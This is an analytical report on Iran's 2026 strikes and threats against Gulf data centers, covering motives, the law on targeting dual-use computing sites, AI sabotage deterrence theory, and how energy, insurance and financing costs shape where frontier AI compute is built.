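
By early April, Telegram channels linked to the Guards had circulated a second list, of 18 companies. It included Apple, Boeing, Tesla and G42, according to The Express Tribune. G42 is Emirati, and Responsible Statecraft argues that it was listed because it chose American partners over Chinese ones. If so, Emirati ownership would do little to protect Stargate UAE, where G42 already pays for the buildings, unless the American tenants also left.

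Iranian outlets published both lists after March 1, so neither proves why Iran struck that day.

The April video threatened Stargate UAE itself, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". No chips were running there, so Iran can't have been objecting to the site's current use. A missile meant for the US troops at nearby Al Dhafra Air Base could also hit the campus by mistake. Something similar may have happened in Bahrain, where a drone hit near an AWS site. Klonowska and Schmitt couldn't tell whether Iran was aiming at the site.

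Iran said the missile strike it claimed in July was retaliation. The Guards' statement, quoted in Al Bawaba's *Iran claims destroying Amazon facility in Bahrain*, doesn't mention any military use of the site. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* reported on July 30 that Iran also blamed Amazon for supporting the US military's use of AI, and that satellite images supported the claim of a strike. The extent of any damage is still uncertain.

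The latest threats are openly economic. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American data centers and AI sites across the region in an interview on Iranian state television (PressTV, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). On November 30 he told CNN that renewed American strikes could lead to the "greatest economic crisis of the century". "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026).

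Rezaei's claim is greatly exaggerated. Stephen N R notes in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence and that the United States is expected to have about half of the global data center market by 2030. In *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*, TechSpot expects a sustained attack to hurt the Gulf's economies without causing the American economy to collapse. According to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026), Andreas Krieg of King's College London told Al Jazeera that the threat was also meant to make Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha talk Washington out of another attack.

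An economic motive would also explain the March strikes. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, suggests that Iran wanted to disrupt daily life and damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. An American company was also a more attractive target than, say, Alibaba because technology companies drive the US stock market. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article published by Egypt Independent, lists data centers alongside refineries and tourist attractions as targets in a campaign to inflict economic pain.

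Iran doesn't seem to have targeted Chinese data centers in the Gulf. This fits the ownership explanation, but there are fewer Chinese sites and Iran is known to have damaged only a handful of data centers, so the pattern could be chance. On balance, American ownership probably made the damaged sites more attractive targets and their location made them easy to reach, while military use served mostly as the justification.

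### Whether the AWS sites served American forces

Farsakh claims that AWS infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing American targeting data. If true, this would greatly strengthen Iran's justification, but his CSIS essay gives no source for it. A nearly identical passage in Responsible Statecraft suggests that the claim is an inference from reports that American forces had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to identify targets in Iran. Because Claude and Gulf banks both run on AWS, the article concludes that "the same cloud" was handling both the banking and the targeting work.

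The conclusion doesn't follow, because AWS has data centers in many countries and two of its customers can be using machines on different continents. The two articles are also too similar to count as independent evidence.

The best evidence for the claim is that the US military relies heavily on AWS. RUSI reports that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding targets, runs on AWS, and that AWS shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with three other companies. According to a 2024 press release on Business Wire, defense agencies could use Claude through a Palantir system supported by AWS and accredited at Impact Level 6, which the Pentagon uses for secret data. Klonowska and Schmitt write that armed forces often want computers close to the fighting, because distance adds delay. These sources don't show that any targeting work was done in the UAE or Bahrain.

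There is better evidence that the work was done elsewhere. A US defense procurement rule, *239.7602-2 Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, requires cloud companies to keep government data on US territory or Pentagon premises unless an official authorizes an exception. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* that AWS keeps all classified and sensitive operations in the United States. He thought the damaged sites could still have held contractors' data and other non-operational material.

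Nobody has said publicly whether an official granted an exception for the Gulf. When DefenseScoop asked AWS whether the damaged sites had any US government or military workloads, a spokesperson referred it to the public status page. In late April, *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found no public information on whether the sites were contributing to military operations. As applied to these buildings, Farsakh's claim is unsupported and probably wrong.

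The data centers could also have been doing military work for the UAE or Bahrain. That would matter too, because in Klonowska and Schmitt's analysis, Iran entered an armed conflict with both countries by attacking them. According to DefenseScoop, AWS publications suggest that Bahrain has moved about 85 percent of its government data to the local AWS region. It isn't publicly known whether that includes any defense data. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites.

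### When a data center becomes a lawful target

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for treating an object as a military objective:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

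An object that fails either condition is civilian, and deliberately attacking it is illegal. Iran, Israel and the United States aren't parties to the protocol, but Klonowska and Schmitt explain that the same rules bind them as customary law.

Whether a data center is a lawful target depends mainly on how armed forces use it now and whether they plan to use it later (its "purpose"). Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon don't make every Amazon building a lawful target, because the particular building has to serve the military. A commander who is unsure whether it does must presume that it is civilian, so attacking a data center to find out what it does is unlawful.

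Under these rules, a frontier campus could become a lawful target even if no soldier ever uses it. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data center could become a target while it is training a model that is in military use, for example by fine-tuning how the model classifies objects. Having once trained a model that an army uses today is not enough to make a data center a target. A developer that trained a model in Abu Dhabi while an army was using it could give Iran a much better legal argument than it had in March.

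Even an attack on a military objective must be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Legal experts disagree about how to apply this rule to a dual-use building, which serves both soldiers and civilians. Suppose an army uses 200 of the 10,000 servers in a data center. The United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective and leave damage to the other 9,800 servers out of the proportionality calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that damage and expect the attacker to spare those servers if it could, perhaps by using a cyberattack against the 200.

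On both views, the attacker has to consider people in or near the building and any foreseeable deaths from causes such as a hospital losing a critical service. Inconvenience doesn't count, so Dubai residents' trouble with their banking apps would matter only if it led to something like severe hunger. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that if an army has backed up its data elsewhere, destroying one site gains the attacker less and so justifies less civilian harm.

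Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers of Queen's University Belfast give the harshest judgment of Iran's March strikes. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), they call the strikes likely war crimes, because no public information supports Iran's claim that the data centers had a military use. Even if they did, Moffet and Travers argue, the strikes may have been indiscriminate, since a drone can't pick out the military servers in a building. They think the reported American and Israeli bombing of at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5 may also have been unlawful, but they had too little information to decide.

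Klonowska and Schmitt more cautiously conclude that the AWS strikes were unlawful if armed forces were neither using the sites nor almost certain to use them, but that the public evidence doesn't show whether that was the case. Because a building is presumed civilian when its status is in doubt, Moffet and Travers have the stronger argument unless Iran had intelligence that it hasn't published.

Governments also have a duty to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible. Moffet and Travers say this means physically separating military data centers from civilian ones. Klonowska and Schmitt mention less demanding options, such as putting military work in Amazon's self-contained portable data centers, or at least keeping it away from health and banking data. South Korea built a separate data center for its defense ministry, so a 2017 North Korean attack on that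 center did not affect civilian services.

Separating military and civilian computing would protect civilians when an enemy strikes a military site. It would also make attacks on civilian sites harder to justify, but it would do less to prevent them. Cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between sites, so Iran would have little reason to believe a promise that a building was purely civilian. An attacker who wants to cause economic damage might strike the building even if it believed the promise.

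### Did distance from Washington protect anyone?

Farsakh believes Iran hit Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely than the UAE because those three had kept more distance from the United States and Israel. He doesn't give figures for the attacks on each country, so it is uncertain whether Iran did hit the UAE harder.

If the pattern is real, geography explains only part of it. Riyadh is roughly 600 kilometers from Iran, which may have helped protect Saudi Arabia. But Kuwait City is only about 90 kilometers from Iran, while Dubai is about 150. American bases don't explain the pattern either. Before the war, the United States had about 13,500 troops in Kuwait, 10,000 in Qatar and 3,500 in the UAE. If Iran had chosen its targets by distance or troop numbers, it should have hit Kuwait harder than the UAE.

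The targets available in each country may be a better explanation. The UAE has 45 percent of the Gulf's running data center capacity, as well as Dubai's airport, port and hotels. AWS had cloud regions in only two Gulf states, the UAE and Bahrain, which are also the two that signed the Abraham Accords. Any attack on an AWS region in the Gulf would have hit a state aligned with Israel, even if the accords played no part in Iran's choice of targets.

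Qatar is the hardest case for Farsakh's argument. Fewer missiles may have landed there than in the UAE, but they halted LNG production at Ras Laffan, the country's most important industry. Farsakh writes in his own CSIS essay that this pushed European gas prices to a four-year high. Tasnim's list also included technology sites in Qatar. Hedging might make a country a lower priority for Iran, but it is unlikely to protect a frontier campus that becomes as valuable as a gas plant.

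### Sabotage as a way to stop a rival's AI

A year before the war, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states might attack each other's data centers for a different reason, to stop a rival from gaining dominance through AI far more capable than humans. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argued that rivals would see such a bid for dominance as a threat to their survival and sabotage it. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference in a training run, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centers. Because every state would expect this, none would make an all-out bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

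The Iranian strikes match the theory's last step but not the motive it describes. Iran hit ordinary cloud sites in retaliation for a war, with no sign that it was trying to slow the development of a frontier model. The April threat against Stargate UAE fits the theory better, because that site is meant for frontier compute. But that threat was conditional on attacks on Iran's power and desalination plants, and Rezaei's recent threats are conditional on new American strikes.

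The condition attached to a threat determines what the United States would have to give up to avoid an attack. MAIM assumes that rivals fear what the data centers will produce, so the United States could avoid sabotage by holding back its most dangerous AI projects or letting rivals check them. Iran is threatening the data centers to deter American bombing, so the United States could train any model it liked in Abu Dhabi as long as it didn't bomb Iran.

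The strikes support one of the theory's assumptions, that a state can disable data centers with cheap weapons and is sometimes willing to do so. They are much weaker evidence of whether China, for example, would bomb an American data center in peacetime and risk starting a war between nuclear powers, because Iran was already under attack. The theory also requires a rival to know which sites are working on a dangerous model, and Iran probably didn't know who was using the buildings it hit.

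The form of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe works only while rivals can still stop a dangerous training run. Air defenses and underground halls that protected the Abu Dhabi campus from Iran would also make it harder for China to sabotage. If their theory is right, China might feel pressure to act before the site was finished.

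## Whether cheap Gulf energy outweighs the cost of war risk

A developer might accept some chance of an Iranian strike if building in the Gulf saved enough money on electricity. The war has severely cut the region's energy exports, but a country that can't export its fuel can still burn it at home. For a data center, the war's larger costs probably come from insurance, borrowing and delay.

### How large the energy shock is

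The International Energy Agency (IEA) calls the Hormuz crisis the largest energy supply shock in history, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz. By mid-November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic meters of gas, according to IEA figures reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). The lost oil averages more than 10 million barrels a day, or about a tenth of world supply.

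Ships still get through the strait, though traffic is far from normal. gCaptain's *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover* (2026) describes some tankers switching off their tracking signals and crossing in the dark. The analyst Rory Johnston estimates that 10–12 million barrels of oil pass through each day, just over half the pre-war level. In October the OPEC+ group of oil exporters pumped 97 percent as much crude as in February, though that group includes Russia and other countries that don't use the strait. The IEA expects world supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter, partly because high prices have reduced demand.

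Oil prices have stayed high anyway. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, closed at $94.79 a barrel on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). It rose nearly 5 percent that day, as Iran's Revolutionary Guards reported that three tankers had hit mines and Trump said he no longer saw a need for an agreement with Tehran.

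Gas has recovered more slowly than oil because it depends on one damaged complex, Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest plant for liquefying gas. When attacks stopped production there in early March, the world lost more than 2 bcm of gas a week, according to Energy Connects' *IEA forecasts the Middle East conflict could mean tighter gas markets*. The IEA expected the closure and the damage together to reduce LNG supply by about 120 bcm between 2026 and 2030.

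The agency's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (IEA, 2026) found that Qatar and the UAE loaded 35 bcm less LNG between March and June than a year earlier. New plants in North America and Africa, and higher output from older ones elsewhere, offset about three-quarters of the loss. The report's forecast for the rest of the year assumed that Hormuz would fully reopen in the third quarter, which didn't happen.

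On November 3 the IEA forecast that world LNG output would fall by 3 percent in 2026, or nearly 20 bcm, which would be the largest annual drop on record, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *IEA Expects Iran War to Cause Record Annual Fall in LNG Output* (2026). By then, 13 to 15 LNG cargoes were leaving Ras Laffan every ten days, about half the pre-war pace, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). European gas still cost more than twice as much as before the war.

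### Why blocked exports can leave Gulf power cheap

Power stations in Europe and much of Asia compete for LNG, so a shortage raises what they pay. A power station in Abu Dhabi mostly buys its gas from state companies under long-term contracts. The government decides the price in those contracts and doesn't have to follow the price in Rotterdam or Tokyo.

The war may reduce the opportunity cost of using gas at home. A modern gas plant turns about half the energy in its fuel into electricity, so it needs about 6,800 British thermal units for each kilowatt-hour. At the European price in the second quarter, which the IEA puts at nearly $16 per million British thermal units, the fuel alone would cost about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. At an illustrative domestic price of $2, it would cost 1.4 cents. A government that sells gas to a data center at $2 may be giving up a more profitable export in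 peacetime, but it gives up much less while tankers can't leave.

A data center also uses little gas compared with what the Gulf exports. Running one gigawatt on gas for a year takes about 1.6 billion cubic meters, less than the output Ras Laffan lost in each week of its shutdown. The IEA also found that disruption to the Gulf's gas-intensive industries was reducing local demand, which should leave more fuel for power stations.

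Some commentary mentions a 30 percent rise in UAE "gas" prices during the war. This probably means gasoline. Since 2015 the UAE has set motor fuel prices each month in line with world oil prices, so pump prices rise soon after crude does. Natural gas for power stations is priced differently, and the state companies rarely publish the price. More expensive motor fuel would affect a data center mainly by raising the cost of diesel for its backup generators.

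### How the war could still disrupt the supply

The UAE gets about two-thirds of its electricity from gas, a quarter from nuclear power and most of the rest from solar. The nuclear share comes from four reactors at Barakah, on Abu Dhabi's western coast. They run for more than a year between refuelings, so a blockade would take a long time to affect them.

Gas is the weak point because the UAE, despite its reserves, imports some of what it burns. The Dolphin pipeline carries about 20 bcm a year under the Gulf from Qatar to Abu Dhabi, somewhat less than a third of the UAE's consumption. Closing Hormuz wouldn't stop the flow, since no tankers are involved. But the gas first goes through a processing plant at Ras Laffan, which a strike could hit even if it spared the LNG plants there. Without the pipeline, the UAE would lose about two and a half times as much gas as the full 5 GW campus would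 use if it ran entirely on gas. It would then have to replace cheap gas with LNG or burn oil products in some of its power stations.

Blocked oil exports can also reduce gas supply. Much of the gas in Saudi Arabia and some of it in the UAE comes up with crude oil, so a country that shuts oil wells because it can't ship the oil loses that gas too. The UAE has some protection because a pipeline to Fujairah lets it export about 1.5 million barrels a day without using the Strait of Hormuz.

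A direct attack on power plants would do more damage than any of these. In March, Iranian missiles and drones hit energy sites in at least six Gulf countries, including oil-processing facilities in the UAE, according to Hart Energy (2026). Many Gulf power stations also make drinking water by desalination. In a shortage, a government would almost certainly disconnect a data center before it cut water or air conditioning, particularly in summer, so a contract for cheap power would be worth little while power was rationed.

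Accidents can have the same effect. On June 21, three days after the interim peace agreement took effect, an explosion killed people at Qatar's Barzan plant, which supplies gas for domestic use. The IEA's notice of the deaths gives no cause.

Lost revenue takes effect more slowly. Qatar sells most of its LNG under long-term contracts linked to oil prices. Brent is about a third higher than its 2025 average, so half the usual cargoes would bring in roughly two-thirds of the usual income, before paying for repairs and higher insurance. Qatar's government could respond by raising industrial power prices or postponing new power stations. Abu Dhabi is under less pressure to do either because it has more savings and an export route that avoids the strait.

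The IEA's long-term outlook suggests that the pressure could last. If shipping risks persist, the amount of oil that needs to pass through Hormuz could fall to 8.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and below 2 million by 2035. Some of the displaced oil would presumably leave through new pipelines, but some customers would have switched to other suppliers or fuels.

### Power for the campus

The planned power mix for the UAE–US AI Campus is nuclear, solar and gas. At full load, the 5 GW campus would use about 44 billion kilowatt-hours a year, slightly more than the Barakah nuclear plant's output of about 40 billion. Other customers already use Barakah's electricity, so either the campus needs new power stations or those customers have to get their power elsewhere.

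The largest addition under way is a solar project in Abu Dhabi that the state-owned developer Masdar and the emirate's power buyer, EWEC, announced in January 2025 and planned to finish in 2027. It should deliver a steady 1 GW day and night from 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries, which can supply that output for 19 hours. EWEC also planned a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra that can start quickly when other sources fall short.

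Together these could support Stargate UAE, but not the other 4 GW of the campus. The solar project's panels are also hard to disable in an attack, because they cover tens of square kilometers and a drone can destroy only a few. The substations and the transmission line to the campus are much easier to disable.

### What a three-cent advantage is worth

Suppose a company can buy power in Abu Dhabi for three cents per kilowatt-hour less than at home. A constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent saves about $88 million annually and three cents save about $263 million.

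Cheaper power saves a lot of money, but the savings equal only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of the hardware and buildings. At $30–50 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, that cost is $6–10 billion a year.

A yearly saving of $263 million is 0.66 percent of the value of a $40 billion campus. If building in the Gulf adds more than a 0.66 percent (about one in 150) yearly chance of losing the whole campus, the expected loss is greater than the saving. The break-even chance is 0.22 percent if the energy price advantage is only one cent, and 1.1 percent if it is five cents.

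Total loss is the simplest case but not the likeliest. The AWS sites lost months of service, not every machine. Using the Carnegie estimate that a 100 MW AI site earns nearly $200 million a month, the same $263 million can be set against several kinds of damage:

| What happens to a 1 GW campus | Approximate loss | Yearly chance that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed when new | $40 billion | 0.66% |
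| Destroyed halfway through a five-year life | $20 billion | 1.3% |
| Offline for nine months, equipment intact | $18 billion in revenue | 1.5% |
| One of ten buildings destroyed | $4 billion | 6.6% |
| Offline for one month, equipment intact | $2 billion in revenue | 13% |

A campus would face all these risks at once, so the saving would cover them all only if each were less likely than the table shows.

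How often such damage occurs depends on how often there is war and how well the site withstands it. At least four of AWS's six Gulf zones failed in this war. If a campus had a 50 percent chance of a nine-month outage in any war year, the cheaper power would outweigh the risk only if fewer than about one year in 34 were a war year. If better defenses and spare equipment cut that chance to 10 percent, war in one year out of seven would be tolerable. The Gulf is at war in 2026, and as of early December nobody knows whether 2027 will be another war year.

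The example leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way:

- Abu Dhabi's heat raises the cost of cooling. If a campus there needed 10 percent more electricity and paid five cents for it, the extra would cost about $44 million a year, a sixth of the saving.
- Lost revenue is larger than lost profit. A tenant that can move its work to another site loses less than the table gives.
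- A developer whose only large cluster is in Abu Dhabi could lose more, because a rival might release a better model during the outage.
- Sites elsewhere have risks too, such as tornadoes. Only the extra risk in the Gulf counts against it.
- The saving and the damage are connected. A war that damages the campus is also likely to damage the plants that supply its cheap power.

Financing could matter more than any of these. If investors in a $40 billion campus want an extra 0.66 percentage points of return a year because of the war, that alone cancels the energy saving. If the owner borrows $28 billion of the cost, one extra percentage point of interest adds $280 million a year.

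Cheap energy alone is therefore a weak reason to build frontier compute within range of Iran. Building there could be worthwhile under a durable peace, or if the campus were much better protected than the AWS sites.

### Why speed can matter more than price

Chips lose value whether or not they are running, so a company that has bought them wants electricity as soon as possible. A $40 billion campus that loses its value evenly over five years loses about $22 million a day. The three-cent discount on power saves $1.3 billion over those five years, equal to about 60 days of lost value. Starting two months earlier is therefore worth about as much as the discount.

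A developer could avoid some of this by waiting to buy chips until the power is ready, but it would still lose customers. At the Carnegie estimate, a gigawatt earns the $1.3 billion in about 20 days.

Before the war, the UAE's average lead over the United States in connecting a 100 MW data center was about that size. The Gulf's advantage may be larger for very large sites, because averages for 100 MW don't capture the queues that a gigawatt can face on a crowded grid. In Abu Dhabi, the government controls the land, the power companies and much of the capital, so it can plan a campus and its power stations together.

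This advantage seems to have partly survived, since Khazna finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW in the year G42 had promised. But a data hall earns no revenue until it has working chips, and the war affects the two main kinds of hardware differently.

Chips are valuable for their weight and usually travel by air. At about 140 kW and 1.4 tonnes per rack, 200 MW of Nvidia's current systems would weigh about 2,000 tonnes and fill a few dozen cargo flights. A short pause in the fighting would be enough to deliver them. Heavy equipment is harder to deliver because large transformers, generators and chillers come by sea, and the main ports of Dubai and Abu Dhabi are inside the Strait of Hormuz. Importers can unload at Fujairah or Khor Fakkan, on the other coast, and truck the cargo across the country, but that takes longer, and the largest transformers need special vehicles and routes.

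The next 800 MW will need a lot of this heavy equipment. The wait for transformers was already long, and even a few weeks' delay in transit would erase much of the Gulf's earlier lead in construction speed. The Gulf is probably still faster for buildings that are finished or nearly finished, but developers can't count on that speed for the rest of the campus until shipping returns to normal.

### What has happened to war-risk insurance

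Owners have to buy war-risk insurance in a small specialist market. Hoffman (2026) interviewed Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, about how that market had changed. The article, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, appeared on April 2, before the first ceasefire.

| | Before the war | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price of $100 million of cover | $250,000 | $5 million |
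| Price as a share of the cover | 0.25% | 5% |
| Most cover available for one data center | $3 billion | about $100 million |
| Share of a $40 billion campus this would protect | 7.5% | 0.25% |

At the old rate, insuring all $40 billion would have cost $100 million a year, well below the $263 million saved on power. At the April rate it would cost $2 billion, more than seven times the saving. Both totals are hypothetical because nobody could buy that much cover even in peacetime.

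The 5 percent rate is also a poor measure of the risk to the whole campus. A $100 million policy pays for the first $100 million of damage, and a small fire could cause that much. Insurers therefore charge much more per dollar of coverage than they would for a policy that paid a share of every loss up to $40 billion. The rate is good evidence that insurers expected some damage, but weak evidence that they saw a 5 percent chance of a campus being destroyed.

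The shortage of cover may be more serious than the price. An owner can pay a high premium for a year or two and hope it falls, but an owner who can't buy cover can't meet a lender's requirement for insurance. Peiser estimated that insurers had $50 billion of war policies in force in the Middle East, sold at the old low prices. He expected losses there to exceed the $750 million that insurers had lost in four years of war in Ukraine, where they had sold far less cover. Large claims usually make insurers cautious about selling more.

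Insurers had already started to pull back in March. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes higher premiums, wider geographic exclusions and cancellations at short notice. If a building takes a year and a half to finish, a cancellation could leave its owner without cover halfway through construction.

Rates may have fallen since April, and high prices don't seem to stop all business. Rashad (2026) reported in *Qatar LNG Exports Hit Busiest Month Since Start of Iran War* that in late November, Qatar's LNG exports were on track for their busiest month of the war despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. But a tanker's owner can insure one voyage, earn the money for the cargo and then decide whether to risk another, while a data center has to stay in place through every round of fighting.

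Large AI campuses are also hard to insure in safe places. Up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured because the sites have become more valuable than the market can cover, according to *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026). The broker Marsh nonetheless offers up to $2.7 billion of cover for data center construction in Britain and Europe, according to Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers' capacity and credit risk under stress test*. That is 27 times the most that Peiser thought he could get for a Gulf site, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Marsh's cover is for ordinary construction risks, not war.

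### Lenders and credit ratings

Without insurance, lenders look more closely at what happens if the project stops. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of an event beyond its control, such as a war. QatarEnergy, Qatar's state energy company, invoked force majeure with its gas customers the day after attacks halted production.

A data center loan could fail in the same way. The builder could use the war to excuse a late delivery, and the tenant could use it to stop paying rent, while the owner still owed the bank interest. Pinsent Masons' *Middle East conflict*, another law firm's analysis, reports that lenders to Gulf projects are again considering such clauses and are more worried about having enough cash. The UAE's central bank stepped in to support them.

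Banks can respond by lending a smaller share of the project's cost, requiring a larger cash reserve or asking the government to guarantee the debt. They can also buy insurance against a borrower's default, but Marsh reports that the insurers selling it to data center lenders are starting to reach their limits. That problem is worldwide, and insurers are unlikely to give priority to a project in a war zone.

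Government credit ratings measure whether a government can repay what it owes, so they are of limited use to lenders financing a single data center. Abu Dhabi and Qatar entered the war with ratings in the double-A range, near the top of the scale, because their savings were much larger than their debts. Bahrain was several steps below investment grade. Abu Dhabi could still repay its debts after losing a whole campus. A bank can therefore rely on the rating if the government guarantees its loan, but not if repayment depends on rent from one building. The Abu Dhabi campus doesn't seem to have a public rating of its own.

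Private developers are less able to take the risk than those with state backing. Pure Data Centre Group, a London company with more than 1 GW running or in development across Europe, the Middle East and Asia, paused all investment in Middle East projects after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its sites, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. G42 kept building, probably in part because it is committed to the UAE's plans, but it can also draw on state money when banks and insurers hold back.

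### Who bears the loss when the state owns the building

When a sovereign wealth fund or a state-backed company builds without insurance, the state bears the risk. The project looks cheaper because there is no premium to pay, but if drones destroy the building, the state has to cover the loss from the country's savings.

The Gulf can afford such a loss. A $40 billion campus is about 0.7 percent of the $5.7 trillion that the six monarchies' funds hold, though a much larger share of any one fund. But a Gulf state would have to replace the campus while it was also losing export income, repairing energy plants and buying interceptors. A war in one region affects only part of a London insurer's business, because the insurer collects premiums from all over the world.

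At Stargate UAE, G42 pays for the buildings, but it is less clear who owns the chips, which cost more. If chips account for three-quarters of the cost of a $40 billion campus, their owner stands to lose $30 billion and the owner of the buildings $10 billion.

The lease largely determines how the remaining losses are split between the state and the tenant. If the tenant can stop paying rent when the site is unusable, the state loses that income as well as the damaged property. If the tenant has to keep paying, it bears part of the war risk even though it owns none of the buildings. Either way, the tenant loses revenue from its customers unless it has spare chips elsewhere.

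An American company could therefore find Abu Dhabi attractive even if the campus as a whole is a bad investment. If the company gets the three-cent discount and the state owns everything that a drone could destroy, the company saves $263 million a year and risks only an interruption to its service. It can limit that interruption by using the site for inference and keeping capacity in other countries. The state bears the expected loss in return for benefits the example leaves out, such as an industry to replace oil and a closer relationship with Washington.

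## Where else the compute can go, and what the energy shock does there

A developer that turns down Abu Dhabi has to find power somewhere else, and the United States already has most of the world's frontier compute. The war has made the United States even more attractive. It sharply raised gas prices in Europe and East Asia, which import LNG, but not in the United States, which produces more gas than it burns.

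### Where frontier compute is now

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. About 10 percent is in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries combined. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share below 5 percent in 2025. The Chinese figure may be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treated its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses little.

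Epoch AI also tracks 99 large AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of power for their computers. The five largest are all American:

| Site | Owner | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
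| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW (projected) | G42 (likely) | 200 MW | 253,000 |

The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would have about a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2. It would add 1.3 percent to the directory's 15.7 GW total, and its share of the world's compute would be smaller than that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September that the directory, which then listed 86 sites, covered 44 percent of global AI compute.

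By contrast, the 8–10 GW that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have announced equals more than half of that 15.7 GW. G42 and others run smaller clusters in the Gulf, but the region's standing in AI compute depends almost entirely on data centers that haven't been built yet.

Other countries will keep building in the meantime. Since mid-2024, the power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every ten months. If that continues, the largest will be about 3 GW in January 2028, when Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach 1 GW.

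### What gas costs in Europe and East Asia

European gas cost just under $875 per thousand cubic meters on December 4, according to the Russian agency Prime's *Exchange gas prices in Europe fall by more than 4%* (2026). That is about $24 per million British thermal units. In late October, European gas cost just over $29 and LNG in Asia cost $30.50, according to LNG Shipping Stocks' *Qatar goes shopping* (2026).

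The American price at Henry Hub, the Louisiana pipeline junction used as the national benchmark, is in a different range. Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026) reports that it averaged $2.93 from June through August, 6 percent less than a year earlier despite a very hot summer. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Natural Gas Contract Rises 3.13% After EIA Forecast Cut* (2026) gives the US government's forecast for November through March as $2.87.

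For a modern gas plant, these prices translate into very different fuel costs:

| Market | Gas price per million British thermal units | Fuel cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| United States, winter forecast | $2.87 | 2 cents |
| Europe, early December | $24 | 16 cents |
| Europe, late October | $29 | 20 cents |
| East Asia, late October | $30.50 | 21 cents |

Most customers' bills rise by less than this. Europe gets much of its electricity from wind, nuclear and hydropower, but in many European markets the most expensive plant needed at a given hour sets the price for every plant, and that plant often burns gas. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas, but Asian utilities buy most of their LNG under long-term contracts.

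High prices could last. Europe entered the heating season with record-low gas stocks, and on December 1 its buyers were paying the largest premium over Asian prices in four years, according to gCaptain's *US LNG Flowing to Europe as Premium Over Asia at Four-Year High* (2026). Every cargo Europe buys leaves less for Asia if the winter there turns cold.

Data centers that are already running can probably absorb higher power prices. In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Josh You cites an estimate that powering an H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting it out brings in more than $15,000. If the power price tripled, the added cost would take up to about an eighth of that revenue, so the owner would still have no reason to switch the chip off.

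Unbuilt data centers are more exposed. You thought a 10 to 20 percent increase in total costs could kill some projects, particularly those of smaller cloud companies with thin margins, though he didn't name any that had been canceled. He also noted that a developer has to guess the price of power over many years, so a shock that looks temporary should matter less than one that looks permanent.

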